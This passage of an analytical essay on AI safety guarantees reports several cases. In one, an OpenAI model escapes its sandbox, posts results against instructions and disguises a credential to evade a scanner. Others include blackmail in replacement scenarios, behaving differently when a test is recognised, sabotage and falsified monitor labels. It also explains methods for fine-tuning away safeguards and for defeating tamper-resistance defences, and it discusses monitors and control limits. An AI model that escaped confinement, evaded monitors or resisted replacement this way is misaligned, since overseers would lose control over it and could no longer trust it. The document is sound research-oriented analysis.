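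However, these tendencies may change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During internal use, OpenAI told it to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out and posted the results on GitHub.

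Earlier models had reached the same obstacle and given up. This was weak evidence that they would respect a sandbox they could escape, because testers can't distinguish restraint from lack of persistence unless the model has a real chance to succeed. In another task, the new model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked an access credential, the model disguised the credential and stated in its reasoning that it did so to keep the scanner from recognising it.

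OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and retrained the model. Part of the problem was that OpenAI's models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and training this one to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

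This is a developer's account of its own model, and it gives no rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model escaped its limits in one session in ten or one in ten thousand. It is still good evidence that tests built for short tasks can miss serious failures in long ones. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

### Whether some input always brings a behaviour back

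Safety training usually makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, some input will then bring it back. They write the model's probability for any text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of the bad component before the model has received any input. It is as if a lottery had picked one of two authors to write the whole text. A reader who doesn't know which author won can work it out from the writing, since each sentence that is more typical of the bad author raises the odds of that author. The model's predictions shift in the same way as it processes an input.

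If each sentence multiplies the odds by e^β on average, then enough sentences will overcome any starting odds. The theorem guarantees an input of this many sentences:

n = (1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

Here ε is how close the model's behaviour comes to that of the bad component. If ln(1/α) = 20 (a starting share of about two in a billion for the bad component), β = 5 and ε = 0.01, about five sentences are enough. Because the length grows with ln(1/α), making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences. Generating a thousand answers and keeping the best one adds the same amount.

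These values of α and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. In their experiment on a Llama 2 chat model, about three sentences were enough to change its behaviour. However, they had to approximate the bad component with a separately trained model, and the behaviour they tested was a lack of agreeableness, which is much milder than helping with a crime.

The paper's abstract gives the result for any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but the theorem also requires the bad component to stay bad after every possible input and to remain distinguishable from the good one sentence after sentence. Suppose a model produces a forbidden sentence at random once in a million times, whatever the input. No input makes this behaviour more likely, even though its probability is non-zero, because there is no persistent bad component to bring out. The example is artificial,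 since real models respond strongly to context, but it shows why someone has to establish that such a component exists for each behaviour. That is plausible for a personality trait and less obvious for one specific act, such as ignoring the hospital's role field.

The theorem also leaves room for defences. Standing instructions from the developer lengthen the required input in proportion to their own length, so an external control that caps the length of users' messages could help in principle. *Mission Impossible* (2024) likewise proves, using different assumptions and a method adapted from work on adversarial robustness, that jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training) still exist after that training. Both results count against a guarantee for every possible input, but not against a claim about how often the assistant fails with ordinary patients.

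### Whether finite tests can identify what a model has learned

A more general argument would apply even if nobody ever attacked a model. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, the philosopher Arvan (2025) compares two functions that a model might have learned: to tell humans the truth, or to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Both fit all the evidence up to that date, as do infinitely many other functions, so no test could tell them apart in time. Arvan concludes that testing can never reliably show that a model is aligned, and that the remedy is to deter bad behaviour as societies do with people, through police, armies and social practices.

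The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. It is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", which means green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, yet people don't expect to find blue emeralds. So the argument rules out certainty about anything that nobody has observed yet, but it doesn't show that the timed function is at all likely. It also counts against Arvan's own remedy, because any record of successful deterrence is finite too.

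In the framework of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, Arvan's functions are two rules that always agree in testing and always disagree in use. If training could have produced either one, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. We need to know how likely training is to produce the timed one, and we can't learn that by counting functions.

The worry is even more serious for a language model than for emeralds. An emerald can't detect the date, but a model can pick up signs that it is in a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. Training also rewards a model for behaving well wherever the developer checks, so a model that behaves well only there would earn the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. Arvan adds that some differences between tests and reality can't be removed, because nobody can safely give a model real control over critical infrastructure to see what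 happens. The work on backdoors proves that, in at least some kinds of network, the weights can contain a hidden condition that no efficient inspection will find.

There is something to set against this. A network that behaves differently after a certain event must contain some mechanism that responds to the event, so inspecting the weights can provide evidence that tests of behaviour can't. Nobody has to plant anything for a bad tendency to arise, but a condition as specific as a date would need a reason to appear in training. (Arvan also writes that users could give a model uncountably many prompts. The number of texts up to a maximum length is finite, though far too large to test.)

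### Training on principles instead of examples

People who want to build safety into the weights can reply that all these failures come from teaching models the wrong thing. A model that has only learned "don't delete files" has no way to recognise when deleting a file is the safe choice. If it has learned why deletion is usually harmful, it can apply that reason to unforeseen cases. Language models already answer questions that weren't in their training examples, so there is no obvious reason why their values shouldn't also generalise beyond those examples.

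The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's work on the blackmail scenario, in which an agent discovers that somebody plans to replace it. Almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had used conversations without tools, and Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

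A developer could get that result by training on the test. When Anthropic trained a model on similar dilemmas, it misbehaved less often in the scenario but did no better on separate audits. The researchers warn that such training is risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. They had more success with documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, and with fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. This material improved alignment even though it looks nothing like the test.

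In another dataset, the model advised people who faced ethical dilemmas instead of facing one itself. According to a second-hand account by Claw Times, training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of situations like the test, and also improved results on the separate audits. If those numbers are right, the model improved more per token from the data that resembled the test less, which is hard to explain if models only memorise which situations call for good behaviour.

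A related Anthropic study, also from May 2026, examined the move from conversations to long tasks. Before the usual fine-tuning, researchers trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow. Fine-tuning on simple, single-turn conversations then improved behaviour in the agent scenario, where the model has to use tools and comes across the opportunity for misconduct by itself, even though, as Anthropic points out, none of those conversations resembled that scenario.

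The most useful independent evidence comes from Bugaud, who found that the Claude models complied with 0.2% to 1.2% of the harmful requests on average. These included requests about surveillance and scientific fraud, which the open-weight models usually helped with. Product filters may account for part of this difference, but we would also expect it if refusals had spread to topics where they used to be missing.

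Other evidence suggests that this kind of training doesn't generalise far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs with models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two groups scored differently on tests close to the training material, but about the same on ordinary chat tests. When tested as agents, neither group differed from a model without the extra training. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, since the companies used different models and documents. But it does mean that documents about well-behaved AIs don't reliably produce well-behaved agents, and that the details of the method matter in ways nobody can yet predict.

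The perfect score on blackmail also calls for some caution. The scenario is well known, and the J-lens experiments showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided blackmail in it partly because it recognised the test. Anthropic has since published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in several of these studies. It belongs to the generation that never resorts to blackmail in Anthropic's test, and it complied with only 1.2% of Bugaud's harmful requests. Yet it kept its original answer on 43.8% of Choi and Kwon's updated items, the worst result of any proprietary model they tried. Some of that may result from its resistance to manipulation. Either way, a developer who had measured how well its training carried over to new topics would have learned very little about how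 it behaves when the safe action changes.

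## Adaptivity and guarantees for a system that changes

A test result or a proof describes a model as it was when somebody checked it. If the hospital wants to know whether it is still running the same model a year later, it can compute a checksum, a short string derived from the file of weights. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the checksum, so a match shows that the file is the same. How much that helps depends on the kind of change:

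- Other people alter the weights, for example by fine-tuning them. The checksum no longer matches, so the hospital can refuse to run the altered file. The guarantee for the original file still holds, but it doesn't cover the altered copies that other people run.
- The system alters its own weights or code, as a program that kept learning from its patients would. The checksum fails after every update, however harmless, and the old guarantee expires each time.
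- The behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed, because of new text in the context, stored memories, new tools or a different way of running the network. The checksum matches every time, but the guarantee holds only if it already covered the new conditions.

### How little fine-tuning it takes

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own paid service. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made the model comply with nearly any harmful request. Harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though by less, and somebody who fine-tunes a model for a legitimate purpose may not notice this. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, warns that standard evaluations often miss such damage.

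A 2024 follow-up paper by Qi and colleagues offered an explanation. In the models they studied, safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of the answer. If an answer begins with "I can't help with that", even a base model with no safety training will usually continue harmlessly. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin, and fine-tuning only has to change those beginnings back to undo this.

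These models are old, but the problem remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that attackers can still undo state-of-the-art safety training within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the weights once. The same is true of unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability. Researchers who design methods to resist tampering often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attacked these models, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make tampering more laborious.

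### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the subject of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions, so 20% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

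The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it. The model may plausibly have learned something more general from the deception, about what kind of assistant it was. Betley and colleagues also produced a version that gave misaligned answers only when a trigger appeared in the input, which ordinary tests would miss.

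Tests after fine-tuning therefore need to cover more than the subject of the training. A hospital that trained its assistant to write shorter discharge letters would also have to check how it responds to a question about an overdose. The wider effects of narrow training can also be good. In Anthropic's work on ethical advice, a narrow dataset improved a model's conduct in quite different situations. In both cases, nobody could have predicted the size of the effect from the training data.

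### Slowing down retraining

Even if no defence can make retraining impossible, a developer might still guarantee that it takes at least a certain number of steps. The guarantee has to hold for the fastest attack in a stated family, because an attacker will look for the fastest one.

Developers can change how fast a model learns without changing its behaviour. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Only the product ab affects the output, so a = b = 1 gives the same answers as a = 10 and b = 0.1. But a small step of gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the product by an amount proportional to a² + b². This sum is 2 for the balanced network and about 100 for the lopsided one, so with the same step size the lopsided network learns about 50 times as fast. It also overshoots at step sizes that work for the balanced network.

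Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this overshooting as a defence, called SpecDef, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Before release, the developer greatly increases how strongly some layers stretch their inputs and adds layers that compensate, so the model's answers stay practically the same. If an attacker then fine-tunes the model, steps of a normal size overshoot and wreck it, and steps small enough to avoid this are too small to have any numerical effect. With a stretching multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning ruined a Llama 3.1 8B model at every step size the researchers tried, before it regained the biological knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

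The same paper proves that an attacker can undo this. If the largest stretching factor is M, the attacker can split each layer into k layers and reduce the factor to the k-th root of M. With M = 10,000 and k = 4, the factor falls to 10, and the attacker has to add at most three layers for each original one. If the defender squares M to 100 million, the attacker needs eight layers instead of four to reach the same factor. The defender soon needs absurdly large values of M, while the number of layers the attacker adds grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

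The proof covers defences that work by slowing down learning, under assumptions that common architectures roughly satisfy. The experimental evidence is weaker, because the researchers had limited computing power and tested the attack on Llama with only one defended layer. They also concede that an attacker could defeat SpecDef simply by merging the added layers with their neighbours. They see slow retraining as a way to prevent accidental damage by ordinary users, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. SpecDef also slows all fine-tuning, so a hospital could no longer train the model on its radiology images.

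### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds. Refusal is a single habit that is much the same for every dangerous topic, so fine-tuning on a few examples can change it for all of them. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to obtain it and teach it to the model, and each fact may need its own examples.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering documents about biological threats out of the pretraining data. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, far more than any defence added after pretraining. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

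Casper and colleagues find that data filtering is durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a simple tendency such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. We would expect this if durability depends on how much an attacker has to teach the model. Filtering can also fail for reasons that are hard to identify from outside, since developers rarely publish how much data they removed. One attempt with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective.

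Other experiments have used harmless subjects as stand-ins for dangerous ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared ways to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, relearning the knowledge took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after filtering out whole documents as after a leading unlearning method, and 13 times as many after filtering out individual tokens. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by regularly adjusting the weights during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

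The multiples are less reassuring than they sound because they apply to a small starting cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that predict protein sequences after removing viral proteins from their training data. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the models' performance almost entirely, for about $50 a run. Casper and colleagues likewise note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. For most attackers, obtaining the right data could be harder than paying for the computation, but nobody knows how hard it is.

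The number of steps also depends heavily on the attack. When Rosati, Zeng and their co-authors fine-tuned the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model at the fastest learning rate they tested, it scored over 60% on a benchmark of hazardous biology after about 126 steps, far fewer than 10,000. Llama 3.1 8B took 10 steps without any defence, and between 20 and 66 with each of nine other defences. The filtered model was therefore the most durable of the earlier defences, though the comparison is imperfect because it isn't a version of Llama.

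In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) then applied the kind of rescaling shown in the tiny network to the *Deep Ignorance* models. The rescaling leaves the models' answers unchanged, requires no extra data and takes one pass over some of the weights. They fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on part of the biology benchmark and tested it on the remaining questions. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs.

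| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled for speed | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to be slow | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The table supports a weaker claim than Rosati and colleagues' statement that the filtered model's tamper resistance is an artefact of how its weights happened to be scaled. Accuracy on the questions used in fine-tuning may partly reflect memorised answers, and on the other questions the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. But rescaling closed more than half of the original gap, and an unfiltered model could be made to look as resistant as a filtered one. The experiment was also much shorter than the 10,000-step attacks, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget.

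The paper's theoretical point doesn't depend on the experiment. Suppose a model has learned detailed features of every known microbe, and the developer sets to zero the final layer that turns those features into answers about one of them. Nobody can then extract anything about that microbe from the model's answers. But an attacker only has to retrain that layer, which takes a single training step in one example the paper constructs. So removing information from a model's answers doesn't guarantee that recovering it will be slow. Recovery also depends on how much related knowledge remains, and for a subject like biology, a useful model retains a lot.

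### The same weights with new text or a new memory

A prompt can supply knowledge that is missing from the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contained the answer, for example in a textbook or scientific paper. Casper and colleagues note that a model with expert knowledge might be better than one without it at finding and using such sources, as human experts are, but to their knowledge nobody has tested this directly in large models.

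Memory can cause the same kind of change more slowly. An agent's scaffold can save notes from one task and insert them into the input for the next. Shao and colleagues, in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), found that agents behaved less safely as they accumulated memories of their own work. For instance, a customer-service agent might note that customers who received refunds gave high ratings, and then offer refunds to people who hadn't asked for them. This can happen without an attacker, even if every stored note is true.

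At the hospital, a patient might tell the assistant that she is a nurse. The model correctly ignores this because the verified role field reads "patient". But if the scaffold asks the model to summarise each conversation, the summary may contain "user is a nurse", and next week the claim appears in a part of the input that the hospital controls. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the consequences of actions, describes a similar danger for robots. If a robot's internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle, every later plan can go wrong, even if each planning step is sound.

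A stored memory only changes the model's input, so a guarantee that covered every possible input would still hold. A guarantee about messages of up to 1,000 tokens would not, because the scaffold may add several thousand more. A statistical guarantee based on tests with an empty memory would also no longer hold. The hospital could record the memory along with the weights and test each new state, but it would have to do this after every conversation, because each one changes the memory.

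### The same weights with less computation

An engineer can also change the function the network computes. A language model normally passes each token through all of its layers. Adaptive computation saves money by skipping layers for tokens that don't seem to need them.

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) measured how skipping layers affects safety in Llama 3 8B, using two existing methods, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip. On a set of harmful requests, the original model gave unsafe responses 8.33% of the time, compared with 41.67% with FlexiDepth and 31.25% with DiffSkip. These rates match 8, 40 and 30 responses out of 96, so the test was small, but other benchmarks mostly showed the same pattern. FlexiDepth scored 65.5% on a standard test of general knowledge, against 67.0% for the original, so someone who checked only whether the model still worked well would have missed the loss of safety.

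The network's earlier layers could often detect that a request was harmful, but skipping a single later layer could still determine whether the network refused. Running more layers wasn't always safer. When the researchers restored skipped layers one at a time, some reduced the rate of unsafe responses and others increased it.

Li and Harris then trained their own method, SafeDepth, to take safety into account when choosing which layers to skip. It still gave unsafe responses 30.21% of the time on the same requests, although it did much better than FlexiDepth on several other tests. SafeDepth leaves the original weights frozen and adds small networks, one to decide which layers to skip and others to stand in for the skipped layers. A checksum on the original file would therefore match, even though the deployed model was more than three times as likely to give an unsafe response. A checksum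 would reveal the change only if whoever computed it knew to include the added networks. To preserve a guarantee, the developer would need to keep both the weights and the program that runs them unchanged.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He represents modification as a rule Φ, which turns any program x into its next version, Φ(x). A program x is preserved if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. He assumes that Φ treats programs alike if they compute the same thing, so whether a program is preserved depends only on what it computes. If some programs are preserved and others aren't, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is preserved.

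The theorem is sound, but the claim doesn't follow from it. A developer who has certified the current version already knows that it is safe, whereas the theorem is about an algorithm that isn't given this information. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification makes it stop answering every input but one. Every modified program is unsafe, so a developer who knows that the current version is safe can predict with certainty that the next one won't be.

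The claim does hold for some other kinds of modification. Suppose each update switches on a routine that the current version contains but never runs. Knowing that the current version is safe doesn't help, and no algorithm can predict for every such program whether the routine will do something forbidden. So there is a limit, but it applies to a method that has to work for all programs and all updates. Gumbau Mezquita himself discusses two ways for developers to avoid it.

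One option is to re-certify every version. The system stops after each modification until someone has checked the result. Each version is a single fixed system, so undecidability is no longer an obstacle, although the amount of computation still is. If a check takes three days and the system modifies itself every day, it must either modify itself less often or always run versions that nobody has finished checking.

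If the checks are statistical, errors also add up. Suppose each check lets an unsafe change through one time in a thousand, independently of the others. If the system proposes one unsafe change every day, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass within 1,000 days. The developer can reduce this risk by making the checks stricter over time, but that requires ever more testing.

The other option is to allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. The checker verifies the proofs it receives and rejects everything else, including many harmless improvements, so it doesn't need to decide whether every possible change is safe. The judge that Melo and colleagues place after the network is a simpler version. The system may rewrite its network in any way, provided that it can't modify the judge or the code that calls the judge.

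Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, and he calls a system narrow once its behaviour has permanently stopped changing. The sacrifice is partly a matter of definition, since a language model with frozen weights counts as narrow even if it can write software, translate contracts and answer medical questions. Many users would be content with such a system, and most deployed models don't change their own weights. The restrictions would be a bigger drawback for a developer who wanted the system to improve itself without waiting for people.

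### Locked and adaptive medical software

Medical regulation shows how re-certification and restricted changes can work together. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change as they are used. The AI devices it had allowed onto the market until then were typically locked, and a significant change to one could require a new review.

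Congress approved an alternative for medical devices in December 2022, and two years later the FDA issued final guidance on applying it to AI software. A manufacturer can now include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without submitting a new application. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new review.

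For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a test set that the maker never uses for training. If a version finds only 93%, the hospital keeps the previous version.

This precedent is useful because it replaces a permanent guarantee with one that is renewed through a set procedure. But the procedure relies on tests rather than proofs, and it works best when a device has one task and a measurable standard of success. Emergent misalignment makes a general assistant harder to regulate this way, because an update meant to improve its discharge letters might change its answers on subjects the plan doesn't test.

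The FDA's definition of a locked algorithm also fits awkwardly with an assistant with a memory. Even if its weights are frozen, the assistant can answer the same question differently next week. We could call it locked if we counted the memory as part of the input, but then the tests would have to cover the memories it might accumulate.

### When the developer publishes the weights

All these procedures require somebody who can withhold an update or stop the system. In April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

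A developer can't enforce external controls on a model once its weights are published. The developer can publish an output filter alongside the model, and a responsible hospital may well use it and add its own permission checks. But anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the filter off, and the developer can't see what they ask or close their account. Thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already available online. Any guarantee the developer makes about a published model therefore has to rest on the weights and hold whatever people do to them.

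Developers rarely test open-weight models with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of such tests. Without them, published safety scores apply only to the unmodified model.

A developer can delay the problem by releasing a model in stages. It might begin with a small group of users, or keep some layers on its own servers so that nobody else can run the whole model. This gives it time to discover unexpected uses while it can still respond. However, attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and nobody knows how well the method would work for large ones. CFG proposes a tiered system in which developers publish the weights of more capable models only after showing that the risks are manageable. Under any such system, the developer can no longer apply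 external controls once it has published the weights.

For a model that people can download, filtering the training data is probably the most durable protection a developer can include. It mainly protects against people who can't find the missing material elsewhere, because anyone who has the material can put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that one unlearning method did stop models from using dangerous text supplied this way, but fine-tuning removed the protection. According to Casper and colleagues, there is still no tamper-resistant defence against supplying such text in the prompt.

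## Controls that enforce written rules

A hospital that runs its assistant on its own servers can put a check between the model and whatever the model acts on. The publisher of open weights gives up this option. The simplest checks apply a written rule, such as "this credential cannot delete anything". A program can decide exactly whether an action breaks that rule without judging whether the action is wise. Computer scientists have studied this kind of control for more than fifty years and have proved much about which rules it can enforce.

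### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main danger was that a malicious user with a legitimate account would write a program to reach files above their clearance. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a defence called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user running that program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write".

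The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

- It is tamperproof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worthless.
- It is always invoked. If engineers suspend the check for certain programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the conditions themselves.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of a proof of correctness.

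Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system read and wrote files on the program's behalf, mostly with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. Testers had also broken into it several times. Anderson held that if such tests find nothing, the system's security is still unknown.

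The concept also assumes that the system has correctly identified every user, that nobody can interfere with the machine or its communications, and that the hardware works. The hospital's verified role field depends on the same assumptions. Even a flawless check on that field will not stop a patient who logs in with a nurse's password.

### The three conditions applied to weights and permissions

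*Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Next Web, argues that a frontier model fails all three conditions. According to the piece, the model is not tamperproof because it receives instructions and data through the same text channel, so a document can override an instruction. It is not reliably invoked because it is a "confused deputy", a 1988 term for a trusted program that someone without authority tricks into misusing the program's authority. Finally, nobody can inspect billions of parameters as they would inspect a small program.

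The strongest point is that large language models are far too big for today's verification programs, so nobody can prove that one makes the right decision about every action.

The other two points fit Anderson's conditions less well. A malicious document leads the model to a wrong decision without altering its weights, which can sit in a read-only file. Similarly, a confused deputy gives the wrong answer even though the scaffold consults it every time. Both are failures of correctness, so neither locking the file nor consulting the model more often would fix them. The article's conclusion still holds for large language models, because failing one condition is enough. It doesn't hold for all trained weights, since the ACAS Xu networks are small enough that researchers have proved some of their properties.

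Now suppose that the hospital's database rejects every deletion that arrives with the assistant's credential. This check can also fail any of the conditions:

- If the assistant can edit the file that stores its permissions, the check is not tamperproof. Coding agents edit files all day, so the location of that file matters.
- If the assistant can find another credential, it can go around the check. The agent at PocketOS did this when it used a token that had nothing to do with its task.
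- The rule is one line long, but the database software that enforces it may have millions. Most hospitals will rely on that software's track record, not on a proof.

An article in The Next Web claims that a small policy engine outside the model restores all three properties. It says the engine is always invoked because nothing reaches a real resource without passing through it. Engineers have to make that true themselves, because buying a policy engine doesn't guarantee it, just as having a check didn't guarantee it in GCOS III.

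One clear advantage of a permission check over a trained refusal is that its decision doesn't depend on how a request is worded. If the model's credential doesn't allow deletion, an attacker can't use it to delete anything, however they word their requests.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor can use only the run so far, so it can't take into account later steps or other runs that might have happened.

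The monitor must therefore judge each run separately. It can't allow a violation that the program might make up for later, because the program may stop at any moment. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these requirements is a safety property as Alpern and Schneider defined it, so a monitor that only watches and halts a program can enforce only safety properties.

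One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first, and reading a file moves it to the second, where it allows every step except sending. If the hospital's assistant opens a patient's record and then tries to send an email, the monitor halts the assistant before the email goes out.

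However, a monitor can't enforce the rule that everyone who pays eventually receives the service. Once a customer has paid, the monitor can block everything the seller does except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. The seller can simply do nothing, and a later delivery could always still satisfy the rule. This kind of rule is called a liveness property.

The monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, such as the rule that every deleted record must be restored within 24 hours. Halting the agent doesn't stop the clock, so the monitor can detect the violation but can't prevent it. Schneider makes the same point about a rule limiting how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. If the rule limits program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

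#### Monitors that alter actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) described monitors that can halt a program, suppress an action or insert one of their own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, which the same researchers published in 2005, proved that these monitors can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. The paper required a monitor to be sound, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it doesn't change runs that already obey the rule.

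Suppose a rule requires every session in which the assistant acts to include an audit log entry. A halting monitor would have to stop the assistant's first action because there is no entry yet, which would also stop sessions that were going to include one. An edit automaton can hold back the actions while the program continues as if they had gone through. The automaton releases everything at once when the entry appears, and if the entry never appears, none of the actions takes effect. Database transactions similarly take effect completely or not at all.

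This works only for actions that the monitor can hold back without anyone noticing. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample, because a monitor can't wait for the reply to a message before deciding whether to send it. An agent that changes database rows is therefore much easier to control this way than one that negotiates with suppliers.

Holding actions back also fails for some simple rules. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. If it always opens the next file before closing the last one, it may obey the rule forever, but its files are never all closed at once. The monitor would therefore never have a safe point to release the actions.

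#### Rules about several runs

Neither kind of monitor can enforce a rule that depends on what would have happened in other runs. Suppose the assistant must not reveal to visitors whether a patient is on the psychiatric ward. A visitor asks when she can come, and the assistant replies "between two and five". This reveals the ward if visitors to all the other wards can stay until eight, but not if every patient's visitors get the same reply. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a monitor can't tell from it whether the assistant broke the rule.

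In practice, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that does concern single runs, such as "never read the ward field before answering a visitor". Schneider observes that ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so a stricter rule always protects at least as well. But it may also forbid good behaviour, and the strictest rule forbids everything. Much of the usefulness that a system loses to controls is lost this way, because a monitor can't check the rule that people want.

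| Rule | Monitor that halts | Monitor that alters actions |
|---|---|---|
| No message after reading a patient's file | Yes | Yes |
| Any session that does something includes an audit entry | No | Yes, if it can hold the actions back |
| Deleted records come back within 24 hours | No | Only if it can restore them itself |
| Every file that the program opens eventually gets closed | No | Not in general |
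| Replies don't reveal a patient's ward | No | No |

Even when a monitor can enforce a rule, somebody has to specify which events in the computer the rule's words refer to. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. An assistant with no email tool might still send information by uploading a file to a shared folder or by putting a patient's name in a web address and visiting it.

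### A simple controller that takes over

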